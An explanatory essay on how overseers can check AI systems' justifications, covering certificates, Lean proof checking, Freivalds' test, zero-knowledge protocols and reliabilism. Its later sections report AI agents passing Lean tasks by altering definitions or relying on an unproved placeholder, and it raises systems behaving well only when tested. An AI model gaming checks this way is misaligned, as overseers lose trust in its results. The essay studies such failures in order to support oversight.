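# Must the justifications AI systems give their overseers be accessible as well as valid?

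## What do "valid" and "accessible" mean for an AI system's reasons?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can give reasons for its answer to a question, such as a proof, a calculation, a summary of evidence or a few paragraphs of argument. These reasons are its *justification*. The *overseer* is the person or body that decides whether to accept the answer, reject it or act on it, such as a journal editor assessing a machine-written proof or an engineer reviewing machine-written code. Overseers rely on justifications because they often cannot work out the answer themselves. For the same reason, they may be unable to follow a justification even when every step of it is correct.

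An overseer may want the conclusion to be right, the reasons to support it, or the reasons to be the ones the system actually used. An answer can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. A lucky guess can be right with bad reasons behind it, and careful reasoning from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a system reports that 8,051 is composite, meaning that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and gives as its reason that 8,051 = 83 × 97. The conclusion is right and the reason supports it, but the overseer still doesn't know how the system found the factors. It may have tried one prime after another, run a cleverer search, or reproduced a line from its training data. This hardly matters for arithmetic, since anyone can multiply the two numbers. A person whose loan application a system turned down may care much more about how it reached its decision.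 An account that reports the reasons the system actually used is *faithful*, and a justification can be good without being faithful.

### Validity

An argument is *valid* when its conclusion follows from its stated premises, whether or not those premises are true. "Every prime number is odd; 2 is prime; so 2 is odd" is valid, but it reaches a false conclusion because its first premise is false.

Mathematics has an exact definition of a valid proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates the one David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". A statement is provable if it is the last entry of such a sequence. The definition does not require that a reader be able to follow the proof. A sequence of ten million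 lines qualifies under the same rules as a sequence of five, and a program can check it by comparing lines.

Few justifications outside mathematics meet this standard. A doctor's findings, for example, make a diagnosis likely but don't entail it. In such cases it is more useful to ask how strongly the reasons support the conclusion.

### Three levels of access

A justification is *accessible* when a given overseer can use it, and there are three levels of use. The lowest is understanding the claim, such as knowing what "8,051 is composite" means. The next is checking the steps, which here takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. The highest is seeing why the conclusion holds. The multiplication helps only a little with this, because it confirms the two factors without showing how to find them. An overseer who notices that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², understands more, because a difference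 of two squares always factors, in this case into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). That overseer can now factor 9,991 without help.

Someone can have one level of access without the next, such as understanding a claim without checking its proof. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), a number theory paper, rests its main theorems on a formal proof assembled with Anthropic's model Claude and checked by two independent programs. According to the paper, a person has to read only the statements of the theorems. The author has confirmed that the formal statements express the intended ones.

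Mathematicians can also gain insight without a correct proof. AlphaProof Nexus is an AI system that writes machine-checked proofs. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), its developers reported that mathematicians found the system's sketches, including the failed ones, useful for understanding the problems. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay on the future of pure mathematics, calls establishing a result and understanding why it holds "distinct achievements".

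Whether an argument is accessible depends on the overseer's knowledge, time and tools, so any claim that it is accessible should specify to whom. *Entropic rates from eigenfunction structure for ×2 ×3* (2026) does this. Its authors used AI heavily and wrote the paper line by line in the hope that a graduate student who has taken a course in measure theory (the mathematics of size and probability) can check each line. Most judges or ministers could not follow it. Even experts may not have enough time to follow some arguments. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) anticipates proofs too tangled for any human to understand in a lifetime, though it says people can presumably still read the ones that exist.

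How much access an overseer needs depends on the decision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, self-control, fitting intentions and "epistemic access", which it defines as sufficient knowledge of one's own decision situation. Overseers don't have to know every aspect of that situation, as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives. An engineer deciding whether to use 8,051 where a program needs a prime can multiply 83 by 97 and reject the number without knowing that it is a difference of two squares.

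*Legible* is narrower than accessible and more demanding than readable. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation legible if a reader can understand it fully enough to spot any errors. Its experiments measured legibility by how accurately people judged solutions under a time limit, which the paper describes as one of many possible measures. A legible text is therefore clear enough for a reader of stated ability, in a stated time, to follow it and catch its mistakes. *Checkable* is a related term, but it concerns whether a verifier, human or machine, accepts correct justifications (completeness) and rejects incorrect ones (soundness).

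### Four arguments about one number

Besides the factorisation, we can also use Fermat's little theorem to show that 8,051 is composite. By this theorem, if p is prime and does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by p. If 8,051 were prime, 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ would leave remainder 1 on division by 8,051. It leaves 2,274, so 8,051 is composite. The number 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ has more than 2,400 digits, but a reader can find the remainder on a pocket calculator without writing the number out. The calculation starts from 2 and takes twelve squarings and eight doublings, and the reader keeps only the remainder after each step.

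This argument is valid whoever reads it. But a reader who doesn't know the theorem sees a large power and a remainder and can't tell how they are related. Even an expert who confirms the argument learns that 8,051 has divisors without learning what any of them are.

A third argument is that 8,051 is composite because its digits add up to 14, an even number. Anyone can follow it, and its premise and conclusion are both true, but it is invalid because the digits of 59 also add up to 14 and 59 is prime. Adding the premise that every number with an even digit sum is composite would make the argument valid, but that premise is false.

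The remaining combination is an argument that is neither accessible nor valid. One example uses the Jacobi symbol, a quantity from number theory: "The Jacobi symbol for the pair (2, 8,051) is −1, so 8,051 is composite." This sounds learned, but the symbol for 2 and an odd number is −1 whenever the odd number leaves remainder 3 or 5 when divided by 8. The prime 59 leaves remainder 3, just as 8,051 does, so a value of −1 doesn't show that a number is composite.

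| | Accessible to a reader with school arithmetic | Not accessible to that reader |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 8,051 = 83 × 97 | 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ leaves remainder 2,274 on division by 8,051 |
| **Not valid** | The digits add up to 14, an even number | The Jacobi symbol for 2 and 8,051 is −1 |

A reader who knows only school arithmetic cannot tell the two entries in the right-hand column apart, because both have a true premise and a true conclusion and both appeal to unfamiliar theory. Someone who accepts both on trust will be right about 8,051 but wrong when a system offers the Jacobi argument for 59. For a number theorist, both entries belong in the left-hand column, and the bad one is easy to reject.

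The digit argument does little harm to a reader who stops to test it. But readers do not always stop, and they have lost a cue that once helped them spot bad arguments. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers of mathematics too, emphasising the wrong things, and that AI "has broken that signal". He warns that AI's arguments "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong.

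### Certificates, proof assistants and chains of thought

The factor 83 is a small example of a *certificate*, which is extra output that lets a simple procedure confirm that an answer is right. The overseer can confirm the factor with one division, without trusting the search that found it. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) describes the same arrangement on a larger scale. Python scripts generate certificate data for a library of formal mathematics, and a separate checker rechecks the data. A bug in the scripts could produce a certificate that fails, but it could not by itself get a false theorem past a correct checker. Some claims have no certificate as simple as a factor. For example, no single multiplication shows that 8,053 is prime, and the school method takes 24 divisions, one for each prime up to 89.

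The checker in that project belongs to Lean, a *proof assistant*. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) explains how such a program works. A user states a theorem in a formal language and writes a proof. The program checks every step against a small set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. In Lean, the user mostly types *tactics*, short commands that build the proof piece by piece. For example, a proof that a ≤ b and b ≤ c imply a ≤ c + 1 can use one tactic to establish a ≤ c and another to add the 1. Lean expands the tactics into a complete derivation, the *proof term*, and a small trusted part of the program, the *kernel*, checks only the proof term.

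If the kernel is correct, no invalid proof gets through, even if the tactics or the AI system that wrote them are faulty. The kernel is small so that people can inspect it closely, or write a second kernel to repeat the check, as happened with the class-number theorems. The guarantee covers the formal statement, but *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) points out that no tool confirms that this statement matches what the author meant to claim.

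The kernel's approval also doesn't make a proof easier to read. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) collects mathematicians' complaints that AI proofs dwell on trivial details and are "not written for humans". Aryal measured part of this by compiling 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and comparing them with mathlib, Lean's main library, which hundreds of people wrote. Intermediate claims normally shorten a proof because later steps can reuse them, but they made 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 13% of mathlib's. Proofs can also be shortened by proving each repeated piece only once. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening available this way, and mathlib's achieved 73%. Mathlib is polished, so the comparison favors the human-written proofs, and Aryal traces most of the extra length of OpenAI's proofs to heavier use of automated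 tactics. The figures measure waste in the derivation, which is at best a rough guide to how hard a person would find it.

A *chain of thought* is the text that a language model writes while working towards an answer. It is usually in ordinary language, and no proof-checking kernel verifies it. Kirchner and colleagues note that prompting a model to write one improves accuracy and that the text can serve as a natural justification, but nothing guarantees that it will be legible. They also distinguish an explanation of the model, which describes its reasoning, right or wrong, from a legible solution, which lets the reader verify the answer however the model reached it.

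### More proofs than readers

For most of the history of mathematics, people could confirm a result only by reading its proof, and *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* notes that understanding came as a by-product. Proof assistants removed the need for human reading some time ago, but people still wrote most of the proofs and usually understood them.

AI systems now produce research mathematics in bulk and with modest resources. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from one unreleased model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and three manuscripts, all without Lean proofs, were soon removed. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release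 the start of a process because people still need time to understand the work, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports.

Checking is already falling behind in smaller collections. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes dozens of AI-generated submissions to a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. A substantial number of them have no expert who has volunteered to vouch for them, and several submitters say they are not qualified to check what they sent in. Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can write them up readably. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and call the October release pollution, arguing that human attention is finite and that large numbers of unread papers use it up. The blogger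 dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, agrees that having to understand the mathematics limits a person's speed however good the AI becomes, but thinks work could still go much faster with a human in the loop.

Code poses a similar problem. AI agents wrote every line of Lean in the vertex operator algebra library, while people chose the targets and definitions. Kirchner and colleagues imagine a more capable system writing very efficient sorting code that nobody can follow.

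Tao considers a mathematical proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a proof assistant has verified it. But understanding is one of the goals of mathematics. An engineer deciding whether to run a piece of code may be content with a check that doesn't explain why the code works.

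## Can an overseer trust a check without understanding why the conclusion holds?

An overseer needs another reason to trust a check that doesn't explain why the conclusion holds. Some checks have an error rate that anyone can calculate. One of the simplest of these verifies matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a language model.

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To find the entry in row i and column j of the product AB, one multiplies each entry in row i of A by the matching entry in column j of B and adds the results. If A and B each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the product has a million entries, and each takes 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions. If an AI system supplies a matrix C and claims that AB = C, an overseer who redid the calculation would need about two billion operations.

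### Freivalds' test

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster method in 1977. The overseer tosses a coin for each column and records the tosses as a list r of zeros and ones. The overseer then multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares A(Br) with Cr. A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r for any r, so if the two lists differ anywhere, C is wrong.

A wrong C passes the test with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row j and column k. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the one in row j. That entry is a sum, and the coin for column k determines whether it includes d. With all the other coins fixed, heads and tails for column k give totals that differ by d, so they cannot both be zero. At least one of these two equally likely results therefore exposes the error.

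*Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic* (2026) gives a 2 × 2 example. A and B are both the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their product is also the identity matrix. The claimed C has rows (0, 1) and (0, 1), so D = AB − C has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). The check detects the error with the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not with (0, 0) and (1, 1), so this C passes a trial exactly half the time.

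One trial is weak evidence, but the overseer can repeat it with new coin tosses. A wrong C passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. This bound holds for every wrong C, including one designed by a hostile system that knows how the test works.

However, the system must not be able to predict the coin tosses. If it could predict that r would be (1, 1), it could submit the false C from the example and pass every time. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore fixes C before drawing r. It also ties the check to the A and B in use, because otherwise a program could verify one product and then use another.

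For n = 1,000, a trial takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, or about 6 million operations. Twenty trials take about 120 million, roughly a seventeenth of the number needed to recompute the product by the school method. This advantage grows with n, because the number of operations grows with n² for a trial and n³ for the school method. Below n = 60, twenty trials take more operations than recomputing the product. *Maverick* (2026), a system for verifying language-model computations that run on other machines, uses a stronger version of the test. It works in a finite number system and draws the entries of r from the whole system, so a wrong product passes with probability at most one divided by the number of elements in the system. If there are more than a million elements, one trial is enough.

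Ordinary spot checks do much worse. With the computation needed for twenty trials, the overseer could recompute 60,000 randomly chosen entries of C, but if C had a single wrong entry, the overseer would find it only 6% of the time. Freivalds' test does better because each entry of Cr depends on a whole row of C.

According to *Deterministic Verification and Computation*, an overseer checking a product of real matrices cannot remove the remaining chance of error and still have the work grow more slowly with matrix size than it does for multiplication. A check that uses no randomness and must be right on every input has the same exponent as multiplication itself.

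After twenty passed trials, the overseer has excellent grounds for believing that C is right, but does not know how the system computed C or why the product has those entries. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call this kind of arrangement "verifiability without transparency". A user decides whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or supporting steps, without access to the model's internal state.

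They also allow for people who make mistakes while checking. In their example, a reviewer checking a 20 × 20 product wants to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. Five trials meet both targets, with bounds of 3.3% and 91.1%. Four trials leave the chance of a false acceptance at 6.5%. Six or more push the acceptance of true claims below 90%, because each extra trial gives the reviewer another chance to reject a correct product by mistake. A number of trials that suits a computer may therefore be too many for a person. The error rates in the example are illustrative assumptions, and Zhang and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably.

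### Certificates and the reason they settle a question

Freivalds' test needs only the system's answer. For other problems, the system must also supply a certificate. McConnell, Mehlhorn and co-authors (2011) call a program that supplies one with every answer a *certifying algorithm*. The user can then detect a bug on the input at hand without proving the whole program correct.

One of their examples is deciding whether a graph is two-colourable. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and it is two-colourable if each point can be given one of two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. Suppose a school wants to fit 3,000 exams into a morning and an afternoon session, with no student due in two places at once. The exams are the points, and a line joins any two that share a student. If the answer is yes, the program's certificate is the timetable.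 If the answer is no, the certificate is an odd cycle, such as five exams in a ring, each of which shares a student with the next. To check that cycle, the overseer looks up five pairs of exams in the enrolment records.

Those five pairs are conclusive because the sessions have to alternate around the ring. If the first exam is in the morning, the second must be in the afternoon, the third in the morning, the fourth in the afternoon and the fifth in the morning. But the first and fifth exams share a student, so they can't be in the same session. An overseer who didn't see this would have a list of five exams and no reason to believe anything about the other 2,995. McConnell and co-authors therefore expect the user to understand why a certificate of a given kind is conclusive.

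This requires little of the overseer, who can ignore both the program's search and the converse theorem, that every graph which is not two-colourable contains an odd cycle. The programmer needs that theorem to be sure a certificate always exists (completeness), but an overseer who already has a certificate depends only on soundness.

A certificate is of little use if checking it takes as much work as solving the problem. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) requires in its definition that the verifier do less work than any known method of computing the answer. But a check that takes little work can still be hard to understand. Planning programs can issue certificates that no sequence of actions reaches a goal, and *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) suggests translating them into ordinary language for human operators.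 A translation would be accepted only if a program could reconstruct the original structure from it.

### Conviction without insight

The ring of five exams gives the school some idea of why two sessions are too few. A zero-knowledge proof would not, because it convinces a verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

Suppose the school now has three sessions, and a company claims to have a timetable without clashes but won't show it until the school pays. In the 1980s, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a protocol that would satisfy both sides. The company shuffles the names of the three sessions at random and seals each exam's session in its own envelope (in practice, an encrypted message). The school picks any two exams that share a student, and the company opens those two envelopes. If the sessions differ, the company reshuffles the names and seals new envelopes, and the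 school picks again.

If the company has no valid timetable, at least one of the 1,000 pairs must clash in every round. By choosing a pair at random, the school catches the company with probability at least 1/1,000 each time, so the company's chance of passing 14,000 rounds is below one in a million. An honest company reveals nothing, because the school sees only two different session names in random order each round.

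*zk-Agreements* (2025) gives the usual formal definition. A proof system is zero-knowledge if an efficient program, the *simulator*, can produce records of the exchange without knowing the secret, and no efficient test can tell these records from real ones. Here the simulator would choose the pair first and then seal two different sessions in the envelopes for that pair, so the school could have written the record itself. The live exchange still convinces the school because the company had to seal the envelopes before it knew which pair the school would choose, much as the AI system had to hand over C before the coin flips.

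In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A mathematician with a proof could make experts "statistically certain" that she had one, while revealing nothing about it except an upper bound on its length.

So experts can be fully convinced that a conclusion holds without gaining any insight into why. They still have to understand the protocol to know why 14,000 pairs of envelopes should convince them. They also can't convince others by showing them the record, because anyone can fake it. If a regulator convinced in this way went to court, the court would have to run the protocol again or take the regulator's word.

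### Models that prove their own answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to trained models. It gives the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but the student can't tell from that average whether this particular answer is correct.

Their remedy is to train the model to convince a fixed verifier, which they call the "anchor of trust". A person writes the verifier and proves that it is sound: on any question, it accepts any wrong answer with probability at most s, however powerful the prover. A model is β-self-proving if it convinces the verifier with probability at least β on questions drawn from a given distribution. At least a fraction β − s of its answers must then be correct. β describes the model's average performance, and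 the model can fail to prove some of its right answers, but soundness protects the student on each question.

The experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 8,051 and 9,991, the answer is 97, and the numbers 36 and −29 form a certificate. The verifier confirms that 97 divides both numbers and that 36 × 8,051 − 29 × 9,991 = 97. Any common divisor must divide the left-hand side, so it must also divide 97 and can't be larger than 97. In this system a false answer has no certificate, so s is zero.

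A small transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 6.3 million parameters gave the right divisor 99.8% of the time when trained on answers alone. When trained on examples with certificates, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers, so more than a third were correct but lacked a valid proof. Further training that rewarded proofs the verifier accepted raised the proved share to 78.3%. The share was highest, at 96.0%, when the training examples also included the first steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the certificate.

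These were toy problems, and each skill needed its own model. But Amit and colleagues count much larger later work, particularly reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, as an implementation of their second method. Developers now use this kind of training widely for language models. If a developer checks answers during training but releases the model without the checker, the user loses the guarantee and has only an average score to rely on. Systems that deliver a Lean proof with each theorem are closer to the original idea, since the user can run the verifier too.

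*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers, and that for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Some researchers therefore train the verifier as well. Where an exact verifier exists, the process can run without people. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* describes a loop in which a model generates proofs, a program checks them, and the verdicts train the model. The program may accept a proof that no one understands at the time.

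### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians faced this situation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours suffice for any map on a plane. Their proof shows that every map contains one of a long list of configurations, and that none of these can occur in a smallest counterexample, so no counterexample exists. According to *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics*, people could verify by hand that the list was complete. The computer's part was too long for anyone to inspect, so confidence in it rests on correct programming and sound hardware.

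A proof is *surveyable* if a person can take it in and go through it as a whole. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) recounts that Ludwig Wittgenstein made this property central to his remarks on proof and tied it to whether people can reproduce a proof and recognise it as the same one. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that the four-colour proof is not surveyable. As *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) reconstructs his reasoning, anyone who believes the theorem relies on a further premise, "Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims". This premise is about a piece of equipment, like the claim that a telescope doesn't distort, and only experience can support it. On this argument, knowledge of the theorem is empirical, whereas people had thought of mathematical knowledge as a priori, or justified by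 reason alone.

Tymoczko did not deny that people know the theorem. He held that someone could know it without a surveyable proof, as long as they had evidence that the computer was reliable.

Tyler Burge (1998) set a weaker requirement, comparing the computer's output to testimony. People accept most of what others tell them without investigating whether the speaker is reliable, and Burge thought they are entitled to do so when a source appears rational and they have no reason to doubt it. If the same is true of a computer, its reliability need not be a premise in the believer's argument, and the resulting knowledge can still be a priori. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* supports Burge's view, though the entitlement covers only the computer's part of the proof, which dealt with 1,834 graphs.

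Burge's condition about doubt matters a great deal for AI systems, because people have plenty of reasons to doubt an argument that comes straight from a language model. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* reports that AlphaProof Nexus, on the way to its proofs, produced some sketches that moved the whole difficulty into an unproved lemma and others that cited papers that don't exist. An overseer who knows this can't presume that the next sketch is sound, but can much more easily defend presuming that the program that checks the finished proof is sound.

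That program also allows a better answer to Tymoczko than Appel and Haken could give, because they had to ask readers to trust software written for one theorem. OpenAI has since announced an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with smooth external forcing, can break down in finite time. *The Wandering Must Continue* notes that the proof comes with a version in Lean. The kernel that checks this version also checks everyone else's Lean proofs, so far more experience supports the claim that it works. But passing the check does not show that the formal statement is the intended one, and it does not make the proof more surveyable.

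### Reliable processes that nobody can follow

A program can check a proof because axioms and definitions fix what counts as correct. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) argues that in coding and proving, the verifier determines whether the answer is correct even if the model was "merely a lucky guesser", but that conclusions learned from data have no comparable verifier. No derivation shows that a given dose of chemotherapy is right for a patient. If the doctor also can't follow how the system chose the dose, they need some other reason to trust it.

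Philosophers call such systems *epistemically opaque*, a term Paul Humphreys introduced in discussing computer simulations. Roughly, a process is opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether its results are right. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, says neural networks are opaque because they perform too many operations for anyone to survey and because the individual operations have no readable meaning. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that conventional simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy are opaque too, and that people may establish trust in a method without understanding how it works.

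Whether that trust is justified depends on what justifies beliefs in general. *Access internalists* hold that believers must be able to recognise, on reflection, what justifies their belief. *Reliabilists* hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Neither view requires the believer to know why the conclusion is true. An overseer who has run Freivalds' test and followed the argument about the coins can state exactly why it is reasonable to believe that AB = C, which should satisfy an internalist. Internalists and reliabilists disagree about whether the doctor, who has little more than a recommended dose, is justified in trusting it.

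Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) developed a version of reliabilism for this kind of case, *computational reliabilism*. As *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) explains it, a reliable computational process gives people reasons to use its results when they act and deliberate, though later evidence may overturn those reasons. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time and whose makers used "reliability indicators" to specify, code and maintain it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) lists the main indicators: technical soundness, the use of accepted scientific knowledge, and a fit with the aims of the communities that use the system.

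The indicators rule out more than an accuracy score alone would. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photos of their faces. It might do well on a test, but it still wouldn't count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality.

Much of this position's appeal comes from medicine. Buijsman cites Alex London's argument (2019) that doctors have often used treatments without a theory of why they work. If a more accurate opaque system finds diseases that a transparent one misses, insisting on the transparent one harms patients.

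### Must someone be able to answer for the result?

Inkeri Koskinen (2023) objects that science needs more than reliable instruments. Scientists depend on each other's work, and on her view this requires trust in people who can take responsibility for it. Someone must be able to describe, when asked, the basis for classifying a data set and the criteria for individual classifications. A researcher who used an opaque system can't do this, and the system itself can't take responsibility.

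Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human minds are opaque too. He describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to plaques in a particular region and cite her training on thousands of scans and her record of accurate diagnoses. But she can't fully explain what went on in her brain, and irrelevant features of the scan may have influenced her without her noticing. If trust required a full explanation, no one could trust any scientist.

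This is a good reply to a demand for full transparency. But it doesn't show that reliability is enough, and Peters denies claiming that it is. He wants developers to ensure that their models are accurate, validated by AI experts, designed with scientists, and monitored. He also wants explanations of the models' outputs to be understandable and sufficiently faithful. The radiologist's training and record support her diagnoses in general, whereas the plaques give a colleague something to look at and dispute in this case. So Peters keeps an accessibility requirement, though a weaker one than Koskinen's. He also suggests that trust comes in degrees, which seems right, since an explanation could be good enough for a pilot study but not for a diagnosis.

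### How much a track record can show

Reliabilism works best where a system has handled many similar cases and people have later learned whether it was right. Even then, ruling out rare errors takes many cases. If a system makes no mistakes in N independent cases, an overseer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/N. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the overseer would need about three million flawless cases with known answers. Freivalds' test gives a comparable guarantee for a single matrix product, even if the system that produced it has no track record.

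A track record is also useful only if the past cases resemble the next one. Success on routine theorems is weak evidence that a system's proof of a famous conjecture is correct, and updating a model changes the process that produced the record. A system that could tell when people were testing it might behave well only during tests. A sound checker avoids these problems because its guarantee against accepting false claims holds for every prover.

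A track record may also not settle what to do when the system and an expert disagree. A reliabilist can tell the doctor to follow whichever is more reliable. But *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* observes that most experts do not claim AI systems are outright superior to clinicians, and concludes that computational reliabilism does not yet resolve the problem.

Buijsman asks the more practical question of whether an institution may *use* an opaque system, and leaves open whether a doctor may *believe* it. Whether an institution may use it depends on the decisions that result. In one study he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive with help from a system that was 86% accurate. They were right 53.9% of the time, against 55.5% for people without help, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 recruiters did worse with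 a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because the better system made them put in less effort. The participants had no independent way to tell which outputs were wrong, so some ignored a good system and others relied on it too much.

Buijsman admits that common kinds of explanation, such as scores for how much each feature mattered, have made little or no difference in experiments. Researchers had tailored the few that reduced overreliance to make the system's answers easier to check. He also concedes that if people still decide better with an opaque system, outcomes give no reason to object to it. His evidence therefore counts against judging a system by its accuracy alone, but much less against an exact checker, which gives a verdict on each answer and leaves the overseer less to guess at.

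The overseer still needs a reason to trust the checker, and people may have to rely on different things after the same twenty passed trials. A mathematician who follows the argument about the coins and runs the test on her own computer relies on the computer's arithmetic and the randomness of the coins. She needs to know nothing about the system that produced C. A manager who runs a program labelled "Freivalds' test" without knowing the theorem also relies on whoever wrote the program. He needs a track record for the program, though not for the AI system, and thousands of other users may have contributed to that record. A customer who only receives a message that the supplier has verified C depends on the supplier's honesty as well, because a supplier who chose r first and made C to fit could send the same message.

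## What does a formally verified proof leave for humans to check?

When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies that one formal statement follows from the axioms. In *Banach Lattices and Phase Retrieval*, de Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues (2026) describe how their group, which studies spaces of functions called Banach lattices, began to use language models and why it turned to Lean to check the results. Once, five independent AI agents certified essentially the same argument, which was completely wrong. Another time, a model's reasoning was entirely correct but relied on a published result whose proof had a gap. A complete Lean proof protects against both failures.

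An AI system that proves a theorem usually gives its overseer four texts: the theorem in ordinary language, a readable proof, the formal statement (the *specification*) and the formal proof. The proof assistant's kernel checks only that the formal proof proves the specification, so people still have to check whether the specification matches the theorem and whether the readable proof is correct.

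AI systems now often translate ordinary mathematical texts into formal ones. This is called *autoformalisation*, and it has made formal proofs much easier to get. Formalising a proof by hand takes about five to ten times as long as writing it in the ordinary way, according to *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026). One member of the Banach-lattice group spent about a month of 2025 formalising one classical theorem without AI. A few months later, the group used language models to produce a Lean proof of a new result in less than 72 hours.

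### Proving the wrong statement

Fermat's last theorem says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Klowden and Tao point out that this wording assumes the natural numbers start at 1, but in Lean they start at 0. A system that overlooked the difference could use 0³ + 1³ = 1³ to produce a certified proof, correct at every step, that Fermat's last theorem is false.

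A mistake like this is fairly easy to spot in a one-line specification, but harder to spot inside a definition. Suppose someone asks a system to prove that 8,051 is prime, which is false. The system could define a prime as a number above 10 with no divisor from 2 to 10. It could then prove the claim, because the smallest divisor of 8,051 apart from 1 is 83. The theorem would still read "8,051 is prime", and only someone who looked up the definition would see the problem.

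AI systems do take such shortcuts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that a large group of AI agents working together passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof.

Cruder tricks are easier to catch. Lean has a placeholder for assuming a result without proof, and an audit that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs, all from one model on one benchmark, for relying on it. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, so an overseer can find these cases automatically. An altered definition does not appear in the list, because it changes the statement's meaning and leaves the proof intact.

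A specification can also be true only because it covers no cases, or only trivial ones. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is a theorem because there are no even primes greater than 2. In a formalisation of a result about the physics of gases and plasmas, Lean accepted a statement about a whole class of functions, and a human reviewer then noticed that the class contained only the zero function.

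Nobody has good figures for how often this happens in current research. When models translated problems into Lean for a 2025 benchmark, an automated filter that checked whether the meaning was preserved rejected most of the translations Lean had accepted, and experts then found more errors among the rest. Newer models probably do better, but the result shows that Lean's acceptance is weak evidence that a translation preserves the problem's meaning.

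de Dios Pont and colleagues have seen the problem in their own work. They say that models often make slight changes to definitions that greatly simplify the proofs. So in their formalised papers, the group reviews the statement and its definitions intensively and leaves the proof to Lean. This means reading the definitions in the theorem, then the definitions those depend on, and so on down to a library that people already trust. In one paper the original formal statement was so complicated that probably only a Lean expert could have understood it, and the group worked on the theorem until they found a much simpler way to state it. They also suggest a practical test, which is to use the theorem in a later proof and see whether it does what it should. This works less well for research papers, since many of their results never get used again.

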